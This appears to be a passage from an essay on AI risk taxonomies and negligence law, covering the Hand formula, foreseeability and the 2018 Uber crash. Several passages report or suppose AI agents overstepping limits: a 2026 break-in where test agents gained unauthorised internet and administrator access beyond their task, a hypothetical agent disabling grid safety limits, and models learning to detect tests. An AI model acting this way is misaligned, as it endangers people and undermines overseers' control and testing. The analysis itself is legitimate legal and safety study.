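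Krueger complained that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* was too ready to call the 2018 Uber crash an accident. Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the post, replied that when things go wrong the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and often "a complicated mixture of all three". One could say "accident" when it is mostly incompetence, "misuse" when it is mostly malice and "structural" when it is mostly incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" meant and doubted that the labels were worth the confusion. Another comment in the same exchange recommended the legal ladder for sorting cases.

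That ladder leaves out incentives, the third part of Clarke's mixture. A company that skips a test because a competitor is about to launch is on the same rung as one that skips it out of laziness, though a regulator would want to treat the two problems differently.

### Negligence as a fourth box

The simplest reform would add negligence as a fourth category alongside accident, misuse and structural risk. This would be easy to explain and would make negligence hard to overlook, but many cases would belong to two categories at once.

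Suppose a developer leaves an old contractor's login open, and criminals use it to steal a model and attack a hospital with it. The criminals are misusing the model, but the developer has also been negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how a developer might exploit such an overlap in court by claiming that a criminal's act broke the chain of causation. The paper calls it "unconscionable" to let developers with weak safety standards use that defence, and would allow it only where someone used sophisticated means to defeat the safeguards. Careless security is a realistic worry. Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

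Negligence also overlaps with competitive pressure. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives at OpenAI to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. That answer looks like carelessness at the very least, but it also looks like the effect of a race, and OpenAI's own account would put the break-in under misalignment.

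A priority rule could assign each case to a single category. Bensinger had such a rule for the old dichotomy. If somebody tries to become a dictator with an AI system and loses control of it, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the person's aims no longer affect the outcome. But any such rule loses information. If misuse takes priority, the developer with the open login is not counted as negligent. If negligence takes priority, the structural category loses every case in which pressure made a company careless, and those are the cases from which a regulator could learn what the pressure does.

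A separate negligence category would also change the meaning of "accident." Once careless cases have their own category, "accident" means that nobody was at fault, so anyone who classifies a case as an accident before an investigation is clearing the company of blame.

### Care as a second axis

A classification can avoid these overlaps by recording the mechanism and the standard of care separately. Other work has split dimensions in this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of a risk and lists different remedies under each, although it considers the model's competence, not the developer's. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, distinguishes the intentions of a system's builder from those of its users. It notes that debates about openness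 focus on people who mean harm and often overlook well-intentioned developers and inappropriate deployments.

With care as the second axis, the result would look something like this:

| Source of the harm | Reasonable care | Negligence | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended AI behaviour | No available test would have found the fault | Engineers skip a standard test | Managers release the system despite a bad test result |
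| Misuse | Spies defeat strong security and steal the model | Thieves use a login that the developer forgot to close | Managers know the login is open and put off closing it |
| Incentives and environment | Each employer automates sensibly, but together they leave people with little influence | A company launches early without considering that rivals will cut their testing to keep up | A company expects rivals to cut their testing and launches early anyway |

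This table keeps Byrnes's distinction, since its rows describe what happened and its columns describe how people behaved. It also addresses Bensinger's fear that the machine will be neglected, because nobody has to choose between the two questions.

The bottom row is the weakest. A poor rating there may be fair to the company, but it is of little use for reducing the risk if a dozen other companies are ready to do the same thing. Recording the competitive pressure on a company as well as the care it took would help, but would require a third axis.

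A single rating per event is also too coarse. In the theft, the criminals acted intentionally and the developer negligently, so each party needs its own rating. Decisions within one company can also need separate ratings, as they do at OpenAI. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May may have misjudged a small anomaly, which would make it negligent at worst. When the company decided to resume on July 7, it already knew that agents had gained administrator-level control, so that decision is much closer to recklessness. Whether it was reckless depends on how dangerous the people who made it thought the agents still were.

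General risks, such as those in the MIT repository, can't be rated for care because nobody has yet acted carefully or carelessly. For these, an analyst could instead record whether a known and affordable precaution exists, which would provide some of the benefit of the second axis without accusing anyone.

### Asking only after the event

The most modest option would leave the taxonomies unchanged and have investigators ask how much care was taken after something has gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena drew up such questions for the Hugging Face case, including whether the developer had seen similar incidents that should have made it aware of the risk, whether the test environment was adequately secured, and how long the company took to detect and then contain the breach. They found that existing state laws on AI incidents require little more than a date and a brief summary.

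The main advantage of waiting is that the evidence improves. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public could not tell a blameless accident from a reckless one, so anyone who classified the case permanently then would have had to guess. OpenAI's technical report came out in August, and the employees' emails became public at the end of September. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) expects the report of those warnings to be "Exhibit One" if anybody sues.

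But the evidence will improve only if somebody collects it. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything the public knows comes from a handful of accounts, two of them from OpenAI itself. The outside report, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, expressly did not cover how effective the safeguards were. Legal proceedings may not lead anyone to investigate negligence either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that the main hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and that it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system is, or should be, a crime. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make negligence irrelevant to liability by treating OpenAI as though it had hacked Hugging Face itself, however careful it had been.

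Waiting for an inquiry also fails for the risks that concern Krueger most, because human extinction would leave nobody to hold one. For those risks, people have to ask during testing, while somebody can still switch the system off, whether the developer is taking enough care.

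## How courts decide whether care was adequate and harm foreseeable

Judges and juries were deciding whether people had taken enough care long before anybody worried about AI, and they do it in a fixed order. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, where judges developed this part of the law case by case, a person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. Duty. The defendant owed the victim a legal obligation to take reasonable care.
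2. Breach. The defendant's conduct fell below that standard.
3. Causation. The breach led to the harm, and the link between them was close enough to make the defendant responsible.
4. Damage. The victim suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

A claim fails if any one of these is missing. Foreseeability can come into the first three, which is one reason lawyers argue about it so much.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on AI agents and American negligence law, Abungu (2026) explains that the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty and can dismiss a case on that ground before a jury hears it. Juries usually decide whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the harm was too remote. In a 1928 American case, a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a distant bystander, Helen Palsgraf. The majority held that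 the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her.

Proving that a software developer owed a duty of care is rarely the main difficulty. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes two duties that lawyers usually recognise, which are to develop reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. A deployer's duty depends more on its relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient, though people generally owe reasonable care when they put others at risk of physical harm. The company in the power-network example both built and used the agent. A court would probably find that it owed a duty to the customers who died, but might hesitate to extend that duty to everyone affected by a regional blackout.

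### A runaway barge

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On January 4, 1944, a barge called the Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, but a line between the barges there and the Anna C's group was in its way. The tug's captain sent a deckhand and a harbour master to check the ropes holding the Anna C's group and then remove the line.

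They readjusted the ropes badly. The tug had moved about seventy-five feet away when all six barges broke loose, and the Anna C drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and had not returned twenty-one hours later. The barge tipped over, dumped the flour and sank.

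The deckhand and the harbour master were clearly negligent. It was harder to decide whether the barge's owner had also been negligent because its bargee was away. If so, the owner would have to bear part of the loss. The most famous formula in negligence law therefore began as a way to assess the victim's carelessness.

Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there couldn't be one, because a barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour than on a quiet day. The care its owner must take depends on the probability that it will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

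B < P × L

In words, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

Hand did not put a number on any of the three factors. He counted more than wages as part of the burden, writing that a barge must not become the bargee's prison. He weighed that burden against a risk raised by short January days, heavy wartime traffic and the constant moving of barges, which made hasty work likely. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away, and this bargee had invented his excuse.

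### The price of a skipped test

Hand wrote of "adequate" precautions, which suggests ones that would have prevented the harm. Most precautions only make harm less likely, so the comparison has to be with the part of the danger that a precaution removes. If P₀ is the probability of the harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, omitting the precaution is a breach when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

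This is the marginal form of the Hand formula. If a precaution eliminates the danger, P₁ is zero and the formula reduces to Hand's original version. Hand's judgment does not contain the marginal form, but without it a company could be negligent for refusing to buy a useless precaution if the danger was large enough. Herbosch applies the test to AI in much this way, comparing the cost of further training or oversight with the improvement a company could expect from it.

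In version B of the power-network example, the company skipped a standard test that would have revealed the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regional blackout would cost $500 billion and an untested agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The test costs $5 million, including the delay and any repairs. It doesn't catch every fault, but it lowers the chance of a blackout to 1 in 20,000.

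The expected loss is $50 million without the test and $25 million with it. The company could have removed $25 million of expected loss for $5 million, so skipping the test was a breach. The test would break even if it lowered the chance of a blackout by 1 in 100,000 ($5 million divided by $500 billion), and it lowers the chance by five times that much.

The two forms of the formula can give different results. If the test cost $30 million, a court would find a breach if it compared that cost with the whole expected loss of $50 million, but not if it used the marginal form, because the test would reduce the expected loss by only $25 million.

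A court also has to know what other precautions the company took before it can fault the company for skipping the test. Suppose a separate cut-off that the agent cannot interfere with costs $15 million and removes nine-tenths of the risk. Once the company has installed it, the expected loss falls to $5 million. The test would prevent half of that remaining loss but cost twice the amount it saved, so the company could reasonably skip it.

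The verdict also depends on the starting probability. In the following table the loss is always $500 billion, and the test always costs $5 million and halves the risk:

| Chance of a blackout without the test | Expected loss that the test removes | Is skipping the test a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $250 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 million | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | $5 million | Break-even |
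| 1 in 100,000 | $2.5 million | No |

An expert for the victims' families might sincerely estimate the chance at 1 in 10,000, and the company's expert might just as sincerely say 1 in 100,000. Nobody has the data to settle the matter. A company would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure to be fairly confident that the risk in each was below 1 in 100,000, and those trials would have to include the strange sensor readings that nobody had thought of. Jurors also make their own estimates after the blackout, when hindsight makes it seem more likely than it did before.

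The test's effectiveness is just as hard to know. If it catches only one fault in twenty, it reduces expected loss by $2.5 million even at the higher starting risk, and skipping it is no breach. Tests may catch fewer faults as AI models increasingly detect them. A company with a poor test could escape blame for skipping it, though it would then have a stronger reason to pay for the cut-off.

The formula is much more reliable when a precaution is very cheap. If the test cost $50,000, it would only have to lower the chance of a blackout by 1 in 10 million to be justified, so even a wide disagreement between the two experts would not change the result. Juries don't normally do this calculation, and victims have the best chance of winning if they can name a specific, inexpensive step that the company failed to take.

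### Proving that the test would have helped

A company can be careless without causing the harm. In the barge case, the Second Circuit thought that the deckhand and the harbour master would have ignored the bargee if he had protested about the ropes. His absence therefore did not cause the barges to break loose, and his employer could recover all its losses from the collision. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, so his employer had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

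Suppose the blackout has happened and the families have shown that the company should have run the test. The test would have prevented only half of such blackouts, so there is an even chance that it would have prevented this one. That is not quite enough in an ordinary civil case, where the claimant must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the blackout. In version B, the evidence is stronger because investigators know what the fault was and that the test would have revealed it. They might never have learned this if the company had deleted the model and its logs.

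In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) suggests borrowing an approach from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, courts can treat the patient as having lost a chance of recovery, and award the total damages multiplied by the probability that the doctor's failure caused the harm. With the invented numbers, the company would owe half the loss. Abungu points out that American courts have also sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made the evidence hard to obtain, which would help the families if the logs had disappeared.

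The company might also argue, to its embarrassment, that its managers would have released the agent whatever the test showed, as the managers in version C did. The barge case makes this argument more plausible, because the judges there considered whether anybody would have listened to a warning.

Agents that act over long periods will make causation harder to trace. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the example of personal agents that remember earlier sessions and send messages on a user's behalf. It warns that the long, branching and partly opaque chains of causes they create will be hard to handle under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Causation is easier to trace in the power-network case, because the agent did its damage by one known action.

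Even after two hundred deaths, a judge has to decide which losses count as damage before anybody can use the formula. Much of the $500 billion would be lost business, and courts sometimes limit compensation for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. If they also left it out when deciding how much care the company owed, the result could be reversed. Leaving aside burnt-out equipment, which would add to the total, two hundred deaths at $10 million each come to $2 billion. The test would reduce the expected loss from those deaths by only $100,000, far less than the $5 million it costs.

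The damage requirement also keeps much negligence out of court. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. A company that skips the test and never has a blackout is as negligent as the company in version B, but nobody can sue it because it caused no injury.

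### Industry custom as a defence

In version B, other developers ran the test on every new model, so the company fell below its industry's standards. If hardly any developer had run it, the company would argue that it had been as careful as everybody else.

A tug owner tried that argument in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day and lost a barge each. Four other tows had taken shelter there, after at least three of their masters received a weather report. The two tugs had missed a later and more worrying broadcast because their radios didn't work. The radios belonged to the tugs' masters, and the owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

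Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not providing suitable radios, even though only one shipping line equipped its tugs with them and the rest left the matter to their crews. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well and greatly protected a string of heavy barges that could hardly manoeuvre. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he said a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

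Hand didn't need to go that far, because the industry had no settled custom against radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, and he thought a court could at least say that those with radios were right. Custom is still good evidence of what is practical. In the barge case, he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, because local custom might settle that.

His rule is important for AI because so few companies build the most capable models. What they all do might be sensible, or they might all be neglecting the same thing in order to keep up with one another. If one developer out of five starts running an inexpensive test that finds dangerous faults, the other four can't defend themselves by pointing out that they are the majority. (If a statute required the test, the breach of that statute could itself help to prove negligence.)

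Under the decision, companies that never look for danger can also be negligent, whereas Critch and Russell's taxonomy leaves a loophole for them. The tug masters had not heard the second forecast, and their employer was at fault for that.

### One blackout at three levels of generality

A reasonable company can only guard against harm that it could have anticipated. But whether it could have anticipated a harm depends on how one describes the harm, and the same blackout fits at least three descriptions:

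| Description | Was it foreseeable? | What happens in version B |
|---|---|---|
| On a winter night, a particular pattern of sensor readings makes the agent disable the safety limits | Probably not | The company wins, and the skipped test never matters |
| An agent in charge of a power network does something dangerous in unusual conditions | Yes, since developers had a test for it | The jury considers the skipped test, and the company probably loses |
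| An AI agent malfunctions and people get hurt | Yes, for almost any agent | The jury considers the skipped test, and the company probably loses |

The company's lawyers will prefer the first description and the families' lawyers the third, though the second is enough for the families in version B.

The second and third descriptions give different results in other cases. For example, an agent that only schedules repair crews and has no authority over the power lines might find an unknown route into the control system and disable the limits. The resulting harm counts as foreseeable if the developer had to foresee only that an agent might malfunction and hurt people, but not if the developer had to foresee dangerous actions by an agent in charge of the network.

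Even under the broadest description of the harm, which makes the blackout foreseeable, the company in version A is not liable because it did not breach its duty of care. The danger of describing harm so broadly is that foreseeability no longer rules out liability for anyone, and it then depends entirely on breach and causation.

There is no neutral way to choose how specifically to describe a harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. When they consider breach, most American state courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. When they consider whether a harm was too remote, they look more closely at the details, but may still find an unusual harm foreseeable. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.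 Anyone could predict that a crashing taxi might kill somebody nearby, even though nobody would have predicted that sequence of events.

Rulings on duty are less predictable. Courts in some states, such as Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Courts in others, such as New York, look closely at the facts of each case, and a judge there who accepts the narrow description can end the lawsuit before a jury hears about the test.

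### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

AI developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did, so they can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Legal scholars disagree about how strong this argument is.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, gives four reasons why AI strains negligence law. He was writing mainly about people who take advice from AI tools, such as doctors and financial advisers, and about drivers of partly automated cars:

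- Users often cannot tell when the tool is wrong.
- People are bad at supervising machines. They react too slowly when a car hands back control, and they start to ignore alerts if there are too many.
- AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that did not previously involve software. Researchers have made an AI system misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and negligence law imposes no general duty to distribute them fairly.

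Suppose a diagnostic tool tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she had not considered. The tool is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, so she may have no good basis for overruling it. If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, a court cannot call her careless for missing an error that no doctor could have detected. Holding her liable anyway would be strict liability, which applies no matter how much care someone took. Selbst therefore expects many injured people to go without compensation.

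Making AI easier to interpret would help with some errors. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because they noticed their symptoms early and received emergency treatment. The researchers had built the model to be interpretable, so doctors could see that this link made no medical sense. But if the model had found a link with skin cancer instead, the doctors would not have known whether it made sense.

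Selbst calls AI errors "functionally" unforeseeable because the user cannot know which decisions will lead to harm. He doesn't claim that such harms are unforeseeable in the usual legal sense, since wrong diagnoses are what one would expect from a faulty diagnostic tool. He compares them to a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, that astonished experts in 2016 but was still a move in Go. If AlphaGo had called in a bomb threat to avoid losing, that would have been unpredictable in a very different way.

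Herbosch considers it enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. A company that relies on an AI system knows that the system will sometimes make mistakes and can usually predict their consequences. The question is then whether taking that risk was reasonable, as it is when a doctor chooses a treatment that may fail. If nobody can supervise the system's individual decisions, the court can examine the company's decision to use it and keep using it.

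The two agree that the general kind of harm is foreseeable, but differ over how much care is still possible once somebody has reasonably decided to use the system. Selbst's worry is convincing for a doctor who can only accept or reject an answer, but much less so for a developer, who can test the model, retrain it, restrict what it may do or delay its release. It therefore applies more to version A than to version B, where the developer had a test and didn't run it.

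Both views also depend on AI systems having fairly narrow purposes. Herbosch limits his argument to systems that perform specific tasks, and concedes that even the category of harm might be unpredictable with a more general AI. Selbst thought in 2020 that such systems were at least many years away. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 went well beyond the assigned task, but it began with a test of hacking skills, so an unauthorised break-in was not a hard category of harm to imagine.

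### Opacity as the developer's choice

Abungu agrees with Herbosch about categories but thinks somebody has to explain why developers should bear the risk of surprises. He argues that they chose to build systems that surprise people. Engineers practise abstraction: they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and leave out the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers specify a goal and let the model work out how to reach it. They gain accuracy but give up some ability to understand and predict what the model will do. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and argues that developers should not be able to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they created themselves.

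He considers three objections. Opacity may be a natural property of complex systems, but developers still chose to build them that way. AI companies spend heavily on making models interpretable, but he thinks they do so mainly to repair a problem they created while pursuing performance. The whole industry builds models this way, but custom is not a complete defence, as the tug owner's case showed.

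The first reply is only partly satisfying. Abungu suggests simpler alternatives such as decision trees, but nobody can build a general-purpose agent out of a decision tree, so for many products the realistic alternative to an opaque agent is no agent. Not releasing the agent is still a precaution a developer could take, but the burden of that precaution includes losing everything useful the agent would have done. The argument works better for the power network, which the company could have left to human operators and conventional software.

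The argument also has a gap. A developer's choice of an opaque design helps explain why the developer should pay for the resulting harm, but doesn't show that it could have foreseen any particular harm. Abungu admits that many of the usual arguments for strict liability also support his position.

Abungu's proposal is nevertheless quite modest. He wants judges to treat any personal injury as foreseeable at the duty stage if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. In his example, a hospital agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state where courts judge foreseeability on very specific facts, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and it might win without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go on to the question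 of whether the developer had been careful.

The rule covers only personal injury claims against developers of highly autonomous agents. In the blackout, it would help the families of the dead but not a factory that lost a week's business. Judges could still deny a duty in extraordinary circumstances, such as national security cases. Juries would still decide on the facts of each case whether the developer breached its duty and whether the harm was too remote, so a careful developer could still win.

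The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage, because people can't take precautions against something they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would remain in the later stages, and that the change might still encourage developers to build more transparent systems. His reply seems right for version B, where the families need a chance to show the jury that the test existed. In version A, his rule would give the families a hearing, but they would probably still lose.

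### Published warnings and unprecedented disasters

No AI system has caused a blackout on the scale of this example, let alone human extinction, so a company might argue that such a disaster was unforeseeable. But researchers, including some at the companies that build these systems, have published many warnings about AI catastrophes. It isn't clear how courts will treat these warnings, and two judges could easily reach different conclusions.

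The tug case suggests that a warning needn't be very accurate. The tugs' crews missed an evening forecast of winds "becoming fresh to strong", which understated a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour that lasted more than five hours. The Second Circuit still thought that a prudent master would have taken shelter after hearing the forecast. A developer probably couldn't excuse itself by saying that it had never read the published research on its kind of system, or that the research had predicted a smaller disaster.

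However, March gales were common on that coast, and the forecast was for a particular day and place. The frost of 1855, for which the court did not blame the waterworks company, is a better comparison for an unprecedented event. But as far as the judgment shows, nobody had warned the company that such a frost was coming. AI developers have been warned of events that have no precedent, and neither case covers that combination.

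Specific warnings are much more useful in court than general ones. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe may establish a broad category of harm, but it doesn't identify a precaution that a company should take. A paper that shows how agents of a certain type disable safety limits, and describes a test for it, establishes both a foreseeable danger and a possible precaution. In *Position*, a paper on AI agents and liability, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue that lawyers can match existing technical research to explicit categories of "foreseeable harms". That would give judges a firmer basis than a general sense that AI is dangerous. Warnings from inside a company, such as the alerts OpenAI received before the Hugging Face break-in, are stronger still because they concern a particular system at a particular time.

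Selbst notes the paradox that if everyone knows a very general AI system could do almost anything, almost any harm it causes may count as foreseeable. This would help victims establish foreseeability, but they would still have to prove that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution.

The Hand formula is of little use for warnings about the largest disasters. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a $5 million precaution is worth taking when it lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16 billion. Almost any omission would then be negligent, as would releasing the system at all, and nobody could measure such a small change in probability. A court could use the formula more sensibly for a smaller disaster with a known mechanism and an affordable precaution, like the blackout in version B.

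## The 2018 Uber crash and the chatbot suicide lawsuits as negligence cases

The power-network blackout is hypothetical, so its facts can be simple, but real cases involve disputed motives and often several careless people. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* wrongly describes the victim as the car's passenger. The only person in the car was Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was unhurt.

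The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport disasters. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it collected much of the evidence a court would need to judge whether Uber had been negligent.

### What the car detected

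The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
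| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
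| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as a new object. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber could hardly have argued that a pedestrian in the road was unforeseeable. It used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times.

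### Two emergency brakes

The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, and Uber restricted them for different reasons. Accounts of the crash often mention only one disabled emergency brake.

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and an automatic brake that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands if both tried to brake. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its brake avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a closed course with a real car and a crash-test dummy.

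Uber's own software could also brake, but only within limits Uber had set. If preventing a crash required harder braking than that, the software waited one second before doing anything, including alerting the driver. Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car only gradually, even if harder braking would have made the collision less severe. By the time the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits.

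Each decision is defensible on its own. A test car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there endangers the drivers behind it. But the NTSB pointed out that the effect of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain, and here the only one left was a single driver.

### The driver and her supervisors

Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up only about a second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But her lawyers said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to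 four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

Uber banned its safety drivers from using phones and had installed a camera facing the driver in every test car. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The company knew that drivers broke the rule, because it had caught 18 of them in the eleven months up to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

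Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB thought this removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining driver. People pay less attention to a machine the more reliably it works, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

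A court looking for a breach would ask what else Uber could have done. There were at least five options:

- watch a regular sample of the recordings it was already making;
- keep the second person in the car;
- install a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away;
- change the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's brake could stay on;
- test at lower speeds.

Uber had adopted the last four of these by December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads with a 25 mph limit. Whenever the new chime sounded, a supervisor also received a report and examined the video. Uber had also rewritten the software, and in a simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

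These changes prove that the precautions were possible, but not that a reasonable company would have taken them all beforehand. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage companies from making them. Solving the radar problem took engineering work, and a second employee in every car is expensive. Watching the recordings would have taken only some of the supervisors' time, so under the Hand formula, Uber's failure to watch them would be the hardest omission to defend. Removing the second driver would be the next hardest, because Uber had been paying for one until about five months before the crash.

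### Three explanations and a disputed motive

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash to illustrate how incentives create risk. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to save her, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that commentators who at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system had missed the main problem.

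In a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Krueger put more of the blame on the people who made the choice. He found it hard to imagine that they didn't realise the cars would become less safe, and thought they had chosen "looking good" over safety. He allowed that they might have told themselves it would make little difference, or that their livelihoods left them no choice.

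The first explanation looks better now than it did in early 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, because the NTSB has since published its findings. The sensors detected an object early, but the software misclassified it and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Volvo's brake might still have saved Herzberg. The failure to recognise a pedestrian and the decision to disable the brake both contributed to her death.

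The claims about motive are less secure. They match a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal documents. The employees alleged that managers feared for the project and wanted to give the new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

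The timing is suspicious, but the engineers gave safety as their reason. They wrote that emergency manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber said it wanted to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, which could refer to safety, comfort or both. The final report attributes the restrictions to radar interference and false alarms, not to rivalry or a wish to please the boss.

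Zwetsloot and Dafoe stated as fact a claim that rests mainly on the word of unnamed insiders. The claim may still be true, since an engineer can want a car to be both safer and smoother, and people seldom write the less flattering reason in an email. It is more plausible for Uber's own software than for Volvo's brake, which involved a specific technical conflict. The general claim about incentives has better evidence. Business Insider reports that Uber later admitted that its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives". The company had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of success, which could discourage drivers from taking control.

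A negligence claim doesn't depend on settling any of this, because a company can be careless even with the best intentions. Even if the engineers meant everything in their email, they were relying entirely on the driver's alertness. The company had recently removed the second person from the car, and hardly anyone was checking whether drivers watched the road.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement added to the report that the crash was not an accident, because accidents are "unpredictable and unforeseeable". He thought the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. The families' lawyers in the blackout case would want to describe the harm the same way, and Krueger's complaint about the word "accident" is similar.

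### Who faced charges

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs.

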